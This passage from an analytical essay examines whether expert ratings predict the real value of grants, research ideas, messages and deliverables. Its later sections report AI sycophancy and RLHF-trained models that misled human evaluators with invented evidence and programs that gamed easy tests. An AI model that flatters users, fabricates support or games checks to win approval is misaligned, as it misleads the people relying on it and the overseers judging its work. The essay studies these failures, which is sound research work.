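Corrections for noise depend just as much on what researchers assume. Sackett's team first assumed that measures of job performance have a reliability of 0.60. They later learned of evidence that the figure for managers is 0.46. Using it raised their estimate for assessment centres, where candidates work through simulated management tasks, from 0.29 to 0.33, although the observed correlation had not changed. Schoen (2023), in *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions*, welcomed the lower estimates but doubted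 that corrected figures should be used for hiring decisions at all.

Most of these hiring studies also measured performance by asking supervisors to rate it. An assessor and a supervisor may both like a confident manner, so part of the correlation could reflect that shared preference. Sales or production records would be a stricter test, and some of the studies used them.

Correcting the NIH figures is easier to justify than correcting those from most concurrent hiring studies, because NIH scores largely decided which applications the agency funded. But nobody can say how large the correction should be without knowing what the rejected applications would have produced, as the estimates of 0.21 and 0.45 show.

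### What citations miss

Even a perfect correction would only show how well ratings predict citations. Erosheva and colleagues point out that grant review has no accepted gold standard, and that critics object to using citations instead because citations do not track novelty, rigour or potential. A careful study that finds a drug useless may save patients from taking it but receive few citations because it gives other scientists little to build on. Scientists may cite a flawed study many times to criticise it. Engineers can use a method every day without writing papers that cite it.

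The results also depend on when researchers measure success. Ginsburgh compared the winners of the Academy Award for best picture from 1950 to 1980 with lists of the best films of all time from the late 1990s. In 18 of the 31 years, the award did not go to the film that later critics rated highest. In 1952 *The Greatest Show on Earth* won, while *Singin' in the Rain*, which is on all three of the lists he used, was not nominated. Yet award winners earned more at the box office than other films. The voters would therefore look better in a study of ticket sales alone than in a study of critics' opinions 40 years later, though the later lists are also expert opinions. Citation counts taken after five years could similarly favour work that suits the fashions of the time.

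Averaging over many papers reduces the random error in citations, but does not help if papers are consistently cited for something other than their quality. If clear writing impresses referees and also attracts readers, ratings will predict citations better than they predict quality. Ratings will predict citations worse than they predict quality if referees reward rigour but readers prefer surprising results.

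These errors can be large even when citations are a good measure. If citations correlate at 0.8 with the real value of papers, and referees' ratings correlate at 0.30 with citations, the ratings' correlation with real value could be anywhere from −0.33 to 0.81. The extremes are unlikely, since referees would have to be very good or very bad at judging exactly the qualities that citations miss. Narrowing the range would require measuring an outcome closer to real value, such as whether a result replicates or a treatment works.

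## Whether experts can foresee how untested work will perform

Researchers can avoid relying on citations if they record what experts think of an idea, have someone carry it out and see how well it works. This takes so much work that few have done it on a large scale. Asking experts to forecast experiments that are already under way takes less work, and several teams have done so for political messages, exercise programmes and research methods.

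### Research ideas before and after testing

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) followed 43 research ideas from proposal to finished project. Each idea was a new way of prompting a language model, for example to make it less biased or better at maths. Human experts wrote 19, and an AI system built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the other 24. In an earlier study by the same team, expert reviewers had scored the proposals without knowing who or what wrote them.

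The team then recruited 43 researchers to carry out one idea each. The researchers named the topics they preferred and received a random idea from those topics, so nobody could pick the most promising one. They had three months and worked 103 hours on average. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the method. Each handed in code and a short paper. Four or five experts from a panel of 58 reviewed each project blind and scored it from 1 to 10.

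| Average score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The effectiveness scores matter most here. Before the experiments, reviewers could only guess how well a method would work, and they rated the AI ideas more than a point higher than the human ideas. Afterwards, they could compare the method's results with those of existing methods, and they rated the AI ideas lower than the human ideas. Scores for the AI ideas fell by 1.88 points and those for the human ideas by 0.05, a difference that would very rarely occur by chance.

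It is less clear that the human ideas were better in the end. Their final lead in effectiveness is statistically significant if each of the 181 reviews counts separately. But several reviews of one project provide little evidence about human ideas in general, so it is safer to count each idea once, and then the lead could easily be due to chance.

The average effectiveness score of the human ideas barely changed, but this does not show that reviewers could tell which ideas would work. The correlation between an idea's earlier and later effectiveness scores was 0.02 for human ideas and 0.17 for AI ideas, and reviewers with no foresight would be expected to get zero. For overall scores, the correlations were 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. For excitement, the correlation among AI ideas was −0.32, so the proposals that reviewers first found more exciting tended to get lower excitement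 scores than the others later.

With 24 ideas, a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to be distinguishable from zero, and none of these does. The figure of 0.17 is also compatible with a true correlation of 0.5, so the study doesn't establish how well reviewers can judge individual ideas. It provides stronger evidence that they overrated the AI ideas as a group, an error that adding reviewers would not have corrected.

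### What the reviewers missed

Si and colleagues sorted the reviewers' comments by subject to find out why the scores had changed. Reviewers of the proposals seldom discussed the design of the experiments and often assumed that the method would work. One wrote of an AI idea, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper." Reviewers of the finished projects almost always discussed the results, and also noticed missing comparisons with existing methods, unsuitable measures and high computing requirements.

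Some of these faults were visible in the proposals. One AI idea called for a dataset that does not exist, and another relied on two datasets that lacked the information it needed. A reviewer could have discovered both problems by looking up the datasets, just as a reader of the Deloitte report could have looked up its footnotes. But reviewers had no such way to check whether a proposed method would work better than competing methods.

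Other proposals called for more work than a small project could do. One AI idea, about adapting a model's answers to different cultures, included a study with native speakers, which was a major reason for its high excitement scores. To save time and money, the researcher who carried it out used an AI judge instead, and a later reviewer complained about the lack of human evaluation. Researchers replaced human studies in this way for six AI ideas and no human ideas. When Si and colleagues excluded those six, the AI ideas' scores still fell much more than the human ideas' scores.

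The study is limited as evidence on this question because its later outcome is another expert rating. The second panel may have liked a well-written paper for the same reasons the first liked a well-written proposal. But the second panel had measured results to read, and the form asked whether the method outperformed established ones. Its ratings are therefore a better outcome measure than a general impression, but not as good as the measurements themselves.

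Researchers also spent less time on the AI ideas, averaging 94 hours compared with 113 for the human ones. That might have lowered the AI scores, although the panel gave both groups' code the same average score and judged both about equally faithful to the original plans. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024 and current models are far stronger, so the study is poor evidence about how good their ideas are. It is better evidence about reviewers, who would have the same difficulty with any proposal that looks better on paper than it works in practice.

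A smaller comparison also suggests that the text of an idea is a poor guide to how it will perform. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, paired 26 ideas that researchers had carried out with rewritten versions that nobody had tested. In a blind comparison of the texts alone, the untested version was rated higher in 10 of the 26 pairs, while chance would give about 13. Some of the rewrites may have been improvements, since they were never tested.

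### Picking the better method

AI researchers often run competing methods on the same benchmarks, or standard tests, so their results can be compared. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) used such comparisons to test forecasts in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They took pairs of methods from published papers, removed the results, and asked which method had done better on more of the benchmarks, a question that guessing would get right half the time.

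For each of five topics, the team recruited five researchers with relevant experience, who had written an average of 19 papers each. They judged 45 pairs in all and spent about nine minutes on each. The majority vote was right for 22 pairs, or 48.9%. That is no better than guessing, but with only 45 pairs, the experts' real accuracy could plausibly be from about 35% to 63%.

Wen and colleagues also report that the best experts, one per topic, together got 60% of pairs right. This is no evidence that some experts knew more than others, because the best were picked by their scores on these same pairs. If five people guess independently about nine pairs, the highest scorer will get nearly 70% right on average.

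The experts agreed with their own majority 75% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare to the agreement between conference reviewers. Five people tossing coins would agree with their majority 69% of the time. So the experts shared some opinions about what makes a method promising, but those opinions did not help them pick the better method. In some pairs, they often chose the more mathematical method even though it was worse. Heavy mathematics may influence specialists in the way a clean table influences transport planners.

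This was a hard test. The team's own AI system, trained on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs, was right about 77% of the time on the full set of 1,585 pairs but only 64.4% of the time on the 45 the experts judged. Experts might have beaten chance on easier pairs, or if they had spent an afternoon on each one.

### Messages that persuade

Political consultants make a forecast whenever they choose a message. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (2024), David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and two colleagues tested 172 messages about 21 issues, such as legalising marijuana and cancelling student debt. They showed the messages to randomly chosen members of the public and compared their opinions with those of people who had seen none. They then asked 1,524 campaign professionals and 21,247 laypeople to predict how well each message had worked.

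Political professionals and members of the public were both barely better at picking the more persuasive of two messages than random guessing, which would be right half the time. According to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), 91% of the professionals said they were directly involved in developing messages. Professionals with more experience, or with expertise in the issue, did no better than the rest.

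Campaigners had already used these messages, and professionals had presumably thrown out many bad drafts. The study, like those of funded grants, may therefore have missed an ability to reject very bad work. But it did test the ability to choose among decent messages, which campaigns also pay consultants to do.

### Gym visits and vaccinations

In the 2021 paper *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science*, Milkman, Gromet and colleagues reported an experiment on 61,293 members of an American gym chain. Thirty scientists designed 54 four-week programmes, one of which served as the comparison. The others used reminders, small rewards and similar methods to get people to exercise more. About 45% of the programmes increased weekly visits, by 9 to 27%. The most effective one gave people a small reward for coming back after a missed workout.

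Outside forecasters, including professors and people who design such programmes for companies, could not tell which programmes would work best. Timmerman Report's *Beware of the expert fallacy but dont fall into the cynicism trap* (2022) quotes the finding of "no robust correlations" between the forecasts and the results, which is what guessing would produce.

The professionals also greatly overestimated the programmes' effects. Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, reports that they expected the average programme to add 2.5 gym visits a week, but it added about one every six weeks. Bowen compared very simple rules with forecasts made by 640 behavioural scientists in five studies. In the gym study, the rule "nothing will work" had much smaller errors than the professionals did.

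In another of the five studies, psychologists estimated the chance that published experiments would replicate, meaning that a new team would get the same result. They gave the average experiment a 54% chance, but about a third replicated. Someone who gave every experiment a 50% chance would have had smaller errors.

Bowen's comparison heavily penalises excessive optimism. A forecaster who ranks ten programmes perfectly but thinks each will work five times better than it does will lose to the rule "nothing will work", which cannot rank programmes at all. A gym choosing one programme would still do better to hire the forecaster. For comparing deliverables, predicting their order matters more than predicting the size of their effects, so the missing correlation in the gym study is more worrying than the optimism.

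Jason Collins, a writer on behavioural science, doubts that the gym study properly tested whether forecasters could rank the programmes. In *Megastudy scepticism* (2022), he points out that each person forecast only three programmes, so each programme received about 17 forecasts from laypeople, nine from professors and five from professionals. Few forecasters could compare similar programmes. The results were also noisy, and even the best programme was statistically distinguishable from fewer than half of the others. As with grants and citations, noise in both the forecasts and the outcome would hide much of any skill the forecasters had.

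A later study of 22 text messages about flu vaccination avoided most of these problems, because the forecasters saw all the messages and the results differed more clearly. According to Collins, the forecasts of scientists who had helped design the messages had no correlation with the vaccination rates, but laypeople's forecasts had a correlation of 0.6. The outcome was therefore partly predictable. Perhaps the laypeople imagined receiving each message, while the scientists thought about theories. Neither group picked the most effective message.

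Experts do better in some studies. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 people predicted the effects of seven messages meant to encourage mask-wearing during the COVID-19 pandemic. Academics and professionals were more accurate than laypeople, and the forecasts correlated with the measured effects, although every group overestimated them.

*Academics are more specific and practitioners more sensitive forecasting interventions* (2024) found that academics were better at identifying the programmes that would fail and professionals the ones that would succeed. This is some evidence against the idea that experts are generally better at rejecting bad work than at choosing good work. An organisation might do better by asking academics which programmes to drop and professionals which of the rest to try.

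### Start-ups

Experts' forecasts can be accurate in one industry and useless in another. In *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation* (2020), Erin Scott, Pian Shu and Roman Lubynsky studied startups that sought help from a mentoring service at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Experienced entrepreneurs, investors and executives read short descriptions of the startups' ideas and said which ones interested them. If the experts had no foresight, the ideas that attracted more interest would have reached the market no more often than the others.

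Ideas that interested more experts reached the market more often in fields that depend on research and development, such as medical devices. In fields such as consumer websites and software, the experts' interest did not predict which ideas reached the market. Experts may be able to judge much of what determines a medical device's success from its description, including whether the science is plausible and whether doctors need it. A consumer app's success depends more on fashion and on how its founders respond to their first users, and the app has no users yet when the experts read the description.

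Even if the mentors' interest helped companies succeed, as a high rank helped the pianists in Belgium, that would not easily explain the difference between industries, because their interest should have helped software companies too.

### Choosing experiments, and a signature scheme that failed

Researchers seldom have to predict a whole project from its description, because they can choose each experiment after seeing the result of the last. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) measured this skill on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a separate coding agent ran them. The model used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

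That figure shows that the experts could have chosen better. It compares the model only with people, so it does not show how much better than chance either did. It also concerns a different skill from the one Wen and colleagues tested, because someone who picks a poor first experiment in *TasteVal* can learn from it.

Sometimes another expert or an AI system later tests the work by examining it more closely. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that can resist quantum computers. Nobody had deployed it yet, but it had survived two years of expert review. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) described an attack that effectively halves the strength of its keys. The model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours at a cost of about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according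 to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, September 2026).

Reviewers could in principle have found HAWK's weakness, because it was in the design from the start, whereas nobody reading a plan for a gym programme could observe how 1,000 members would respond. One failure does not show how often such reviews succeed or whether they do better than chance. It does show that experts can examine work for a long time and miss a fault that more effort, or a different kind of effort, would reveal.

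### When intuition can be trusted

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting the mistakes of confident experts. Gary Klein studied people such as fire commanders, who often make good decisions in seconds without being able to explain them. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that intuition deserves trust only when a situation has regular patterns that make it predictable and the person has had enough opportunity to learn them.

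The first condition is a regular environment, where signs an expert can notice are reliably related to what happens next. Poker qualifies because its odds are stable enough to learn, even though good hands sometimes lose to bad luck. The second condition is practice with prompt, clear feedback, so that the expert can learn what those signs mean. Kahneman and Klein warned against relying on confidence instead, because people can feel just as sure when neither condition holds.

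The surgeons who rated bypass videos probably met both conditions, since rough handling causes bleeding in a fairly regular way and surgeons see the consequences within days. Political consultants meet neither condition well. Hewitt (2024) examined 617 advertisements that campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people, and found that common theories of persuasion had limited power to predict which ones worked, and that this power varied with context. Consultants also get poor feedback, because an election gives one result for hundreds of messages and a consultant who chose a weak message may still win.

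Calling an environment irregular only because experts failed in it excuses them too easily. A fairer test is whether anyone else can predict the same outcome from the same information. The laypeople's correlation of 0.6 in the flu study shows that vaccination rates followed some pattern, so irregularity alone cannot explain the scientists' failure.

Research methods seem to be a similar case. The system that Wen and colleagues trained on past results was right much more often than chance, which suggests that descriptions of methods contain usable signs of success. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) has since trained smaller models on 11,488 pairs for the same purpose. Such systems may partly be learning the habits of published papers, in which authors seldom report that their own method lost. Wen's system was right on 21 of 33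 unpublished comparisons from the projects in Si's study (63.6%), and guessing would do at least as well about one time in twelve.

If the pattern is real, the experts' problem is mainly a lack of feedback. A researcher who works 2,000 hours a year and spends 100 hours on each idea could test about 20 ideas a year. At that rate, the researcher would need 300 years to see as many results as there were pairs in the system's training data. Researchers also read about other people's results, but journals publish successes more readily than failures, and a reader who already knows the result gets no practice in predicting it.

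The start-up study fits the first condition better than the second. The experts did better with medical devices than with consumer software, even though feedback is quick for software and slow for devices, which can take years to reach patients. This may be because the reasons that devices fail are more stable. Many of the experts had also worked in industry for decades, long enough to see even slow results.

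It is harder to say whether HAWK meets these conditions. Mathematics is perfectly regular, and a cryptographer who tries an attack can usually find out whether it works. But reviewers had to judge whether any practical attack existed, and each failed attempt is only weak evidence that none did. The best feedback on such a judgement comes when someone else breaks the scheme, which may take decades or never happen. The conditions also concern intuition, and the model that broke HAWK did not depend on a trustworthy first impression because it had 60 hours to work the problem out.

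Kahneman and Klein also stressed that professionals can have real skill in some parts of their work and none in others, often without noticing which parts are which. The transport planners probably know whether a timetable leaves drivers enough time at each stop, because they hear within a week if it doesn't. But they may have seen only two or three cities replace evening buses with minibuses booked by phone. If they predict that older passengers will get used to the app, the city should give that prediction much less weight than their opinion of the timetable.

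## What happens when work is shaped to win approval

Even if planners' ratings predict how ordinary bus reports turn out, they may stop doing so once consultancies learn what planners like. A consultancy can then write many drafts and submit the one a test panel rates highest, or change how it works until all its drafts score better. AI developers do both on a far larger scale.

### Picking the best of many drafts

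Suppose a consultancy writes 16 drafts of its bus report and submits the one its test panel rates highest. Ratings correlate at 0.3 with later value, and both follow a normal distribution. On average, the top-rated of 16 drafts has a rating about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, but its value rises by only 0.3 times as much:

0.3 × 1.77 = 0.53 standard deviations

So selection helps even when ratings predict value only weakly. The chosen draft has about a 70% chance of being better than the firm's average draft. But its rating is above average by more than three times as much as its value is, so a city that took the rating literally would expect far too much. Each extra draft also adds less than the one before. The highest-rated of 256 drafts would have a rating about 2.8 standard deviations above the mean and a value about 0.85 above it.

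This assumes the relation between ratings and value stays linear even at the highest ratings. It also assumes the drafts differ in substance as much as reports from different firms do. Sixteen drafts by the same team may differ mostly in wording, in which case the correlation between their ratings and their value could be well below 0.3.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied what happens at the extremes. They treated one AI model's scores as the true quality of an answer, trained other models to imitate those scores, and then selected answers that the imitators rated highly. For picking the best of many answers, this formula fitted the results:

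true score = d × (α − β × d)

The variable d measures how far selection has moved the answers away from the model's usual ones. The constant α is the initial benefit of selection, and β is the rate at which errors in the imitators' scores reduce that benefit. True quality rises until d reaches α/(2β), after which more selection makes the answers worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as this later stage, in which a higher score goes with lower true quality. No people judged the answers in the 2022 experiment, so it shows how an imperfect copy of a standard can fail, but not how soon a panel of planners would fail.

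### When polish costs less than substance

The correlation of 0.3 can itself fall when producers change how they work. Suppose that planners rate reports like this:

rating = 0.1 × substance + 0.4 × polish + other influences

In this example, a rating rises by 0.1 standard deviations for each standard deviation of substance and by 0.4 for each standard deviation of polish. The other influences on ratings are unrelated to substance or polish, and later value depends only on substance. If careful analysts also tend to write polished reports, so that substance and polish correlate at 0.5, ratings will correlate with later value at 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.30. Two thirds of that correlation comes from polish, which is a useful clue to substance as long as careful analysts write most of the polished reports.

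A firm judged only by its ratings has good reason to focus on polish, even though this makes ratings a less reliable guide to substance. Improving polish by one standard deviation raises the rating four times as much as improving substance by one standard deviation, so the firm should work on polish unless that takes more than four times as much effort. The table shows what happens as firms respond to this incentive, with the spread of polish and substance held constant.

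| Correlation between polish and substance | Correlation between rating and value | Change in value from picking the top-rated of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (careful analysts write polished reports) | 0.30 | +0.53 |
| 0 (anyone can buy polish) | 0.10 | +0.18 |
| −0.25 (polish takes some time from analysis) | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 (polish takes a lot of time from analysis) | −0.10 | −0.18 |

The planners judge the same way in every row, and only the reports change. A study of ratings made before the change would therefore lead the city to trust later ratings too much. If software instead made every report equally polished, the correlation would be about 0.11, because polish was the planners' best clue and it would no longer differ between reports.

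These coefficients are invented, but something similar happened on Freelancer.com. Galdin and Silbert found that well-tailored proposals predicted five-star work before ChatGPT was released, but no longer did by 2024.

### How models learn from preferences

AI developers commonly train a language model in four steps:

1. The model learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of documents.
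2. It learns to imitate examples of good answers, which people or existing models have written.
3. People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices.
4. The first model answers new questions, the reward model scores the answers, and the developer adjusts the first model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

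The last two steps are reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Reward models usually turn scores into predicted choices with this formula:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, the formula predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. The reward model is trained on which answer people chose, not on whether the answer was right or helped the user.

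*Sycophancy* is an AI model's tendency to say what pleases the person judging it at the expense of accuracy or usefulness. This process can produce it without anyone intending to. If people are slightly more likely to choose answers that agree with them, the reward model will learn to reward agreement, and training will then push the first model to agree more, even when users are wrong.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analyzed comparisons of answers that Anthropic had collected to train helpful models. They described each pair of answers by 23 features and used these to predict which answer people had chosen. The predictions were right 71.3% of the time on new pairs, about as often as those of a large preference model trained on the same data. Other things being equal, people were more likely to choose the answer that matched the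 user's beliefs.

Many researchers took this as the main cause of sycophancy, but two studies from late 2026 cast doubt on that. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three sets of human comparisons, including the one Sharma's team used. In that set, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In the remaining pairs, the two answers did not differ in agreeableness. In Community Alignment, a newer set from five countries, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%.

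People also often preferred agreement when the user was right, which is reasonable, but they sometimes preferred it when the user was wrong. In votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers, the more agreeable answer won by 23.4 percentage points even when the user had made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter. In Community Alignment, the less agreeable answer won slightly more often on such claims, so the preference seems to depend on who is judging and what the researchers ask them to do.

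In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training. They measured sycophancy by how often the models gave up a correct answer under pressure, adopted a user's opinions, or took the user's side in personal matters. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

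This is good evidence that preference training is not the only cause, and perhaps not the main one. But it does not fully rule out human preferences as a cause, because the example answers in the second step often come from existing models, which may have learned to please people during their own training. The results from three small research models may also differ from those of a company that trains on feedback from hundreds of millions of users.

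In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed how training can strengthen a slight bias in the scores. They replaced the human judges with AI judges, which used scoring guides for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Another model had written the guides without being told to encourage flattery, but the social harmony guide rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." For each value, the team trained one copy of a small model to score well on the guide and another to score well on its opposite.

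After 10 rounds of training, the copies trained on the original guides agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often than the others. The gap grew to 1.66 points after 500 rounds and 2.95 points after 1,000, when the rates were 39.9% and 36.9% and all 20 pairs differed in the same direction. The team had deliberately picked values likely to have this effect, and values picked at random gave mixed results. The experiment therefore shows that training can amplify such a bias, but it didn't measure how often developers introduce one by accident.

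### Training that misled evaluators

Besides agreeing with the user, a model can learn to win approval by making its wrong answers harder to detect. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using tasks with known right answers so that they could measure approval and correctness separately.

In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test in a set averaging 34. The team trained one version of the question-answering model on judgements of similar arguments and another on votes from Chatbot Arena. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied mostly on simple tests of their own.

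Thirty-five freelancers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, evaluated the first task. They had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten computing and electronics students evaluated the programs, and they had ten minutes for each one and could run it. All the evaluators earned more for correct verdicts, and none knew whether an answer came from before or after the training.

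| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers only the questions or problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so both results are for the same material. After the first kind of training, evaluators did worse than chance.

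The evaluators' comments help explain why. Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the untrained version's evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and it sometimes began arguing for one answer and ended up defending the other. The trained version was more consistent. In one case, it convinced the evaluator of a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up statistics. Training had made the wrong arguments easier to follow, and an argument that is easy to follow can feel true (processing fluency).

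The trained model's programs were harder to read, with fewer separate parts and more complicated logic. Evaluators therefore had to rely on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. One such program passed 26.8% of the full tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's attempt at the same problem. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become careless.

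The evaluators' verdicts on programs correlated with correctness at 0.49, much more strongly than scores have correlated with citations in studies of grants and papers. Even so, training increased approval without improving the work.

The study is limited because its models were small and are now old, and its evaluators had little time and no special knowledge of the passages. Rewarding a model for passing two easy tests is also likely to make it neglect the hard ones. Experts with several hours might have caught many of the errors, though training against their judgements could also push a model toward the errors experts tend to miss.

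### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. It had finished releasing the update on April 25 and began to reverse it on April 28. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, combined to weaken the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback probably contributed, because users sometimes favour more agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not report testing it by removing one change at a time.

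Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend a long time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI put the users' approval ahead of its testers' unease and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

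Here a few experts noticed something that did not show up in a larger number of user ratings. More ratings would not have helped if users generally liked being agreed with. But the experts' warning was vague, and some worried more about the model's tone than about sycophancy. OpenAI does not report how often its testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, so we can't tell from this case alone how far to trust such doubts.

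### Advice that takes the user's side

People can like an answer that serves them badly. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first compared 11 AI models with people who had answered similar requests for advice. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than the people did. They also sided with the user in 51% of online forum disputes in which readers had judged the user to be in the wrong.

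The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or did not.

After the real conversations, people whose chatbot had taken their side felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had received support apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Yet across the experiments, participants rated the supportive replies 9 to 15% higher for quality, so a developer choosing between the two chatbots by user ratings would have picked the one that made people less willing to apologise.

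The results from the real conflicts are weaker evidence of harm, because nobody had established who was at fault and an apology may not always have been due. Cheng and colleagues measured people's intentions right after they read the advice, not what they did later. They compared a supportive chatbot with a critical one, so the experiments cannot show whether people would have been better off without any AI advice.

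*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) did include people who received no advice. Its 1,500 participants made choices in 30 kinds of task, such as investing money, forecasting share prices and dividing money with a stranger. Each participant first said which way they were leaning. An ordinary chatbot then gave 63% more arguments for that leaning than against it.

After receiving this slanted advice, participants who leaned in opposite directions made choices that were closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Their choices should have moved further apart if they had taken the advice at face value. In tasks with a right answer, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations. Participants seem to have adjusted for the flattery and used the information that came with it. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% had predicted the opposite result.

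But the benefit almost disappeared when the researchers told the chatbot to be even more supportive. Participants also liked this version slightly less, rating it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. This seems to conflict with Cheng's finding, possibly because the studies made different comparisons. Cheng's participants received either support or criticism in a personal dispute, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a supportive chatbot with a very supportive one. People may want an adviser who is on their side but doesn't agree with everything. If so, user ratings would push developers to add some flattery but not to keep increasing it.

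### Sycophancy in current models

How sycophantic current models look depends on what researchers count. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 messages to 102 other models, including those behind the leading chat products in September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The imbalance has shown no significant trend since 2024, although models have become far more capable.

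Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a stricter definition, counting agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim called for a correction or qualification. Rates ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across 14 models. Since preference training is standard in the industry, this range suggests that it doesn't inevitably produce high sycophancy. Adding a short profile of the user just before the question raised the rate in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases of 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for the older GPT-4o Mini. Chatbots that remember their users may therefore flatter them more than tests on isolated questions suggest.

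Reducing sycophancy can also make a model too critical, and a consultant who criticises every plan is no more useful to the city than one who praises them all. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more often discouraging, dismissive or moralising.

Small changes in a test can also affect the result. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites research in which measured sycophancy changed substantially when users phrased a view as a question instead of stating it. It also warns that many studies use an AI judge without checking it against people's opinions. Bhattacharjee's team did check its AI judge, which matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of 299 answers. Even so, a model's sycophancy rate on one test is a poor guide to its rate on another.

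### Telling usefulness from flattery

Defenders of preference training point out that people usually like an answer because it is good. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. After preference training, two of the three models in Yang and colleagues' tests abandoned correct answers under pressure less often. Their rates fell from 53.4% to 48.0% and from 50.9% to 45.1%, while the third model's rate rose from 60.5% to 63.8%. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants also preferred the newer GPT-5.2 to GPT-4o and rated it 0.18 points more useful. Models in that market have not been getting more sycophantic.

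Approval rises whether a model becomes more useful or more flattering, so researchers need a second measure, independent of what the judges like, to tell how much of a gain is real. Wen's team used correctness as that measure, and in a further comparison they trained models directly on it. These models gave more right answers, and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often than those of models trained on approximations of human judgement. The same kind of training improved the work when the reward was better, so the damage in the main experiment came from what the training rewarded.

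Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment separates the effects in another way, by comparing people who got advice with people who didn't on tasks with right answers. It found that ordinary chatbots were both slanted and helpful, which a rating of the conversation could not have revealed. Both methods require someone to know the right answer, and nobody will know whether the advice in a bus report was right until the minibuses have been running for some time.

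## What expert grading of AI work has measured

Most professional work has no answer key, so developers who want to know whether an AI model can produce a good bus report, care plan or sales forecast ask people in that line of work which of two deliverables is better. Several large studies have measured how often professionals prefer or accept AI work, but far fewer have tracked how the work turned out once it was used.

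### How GDPval works

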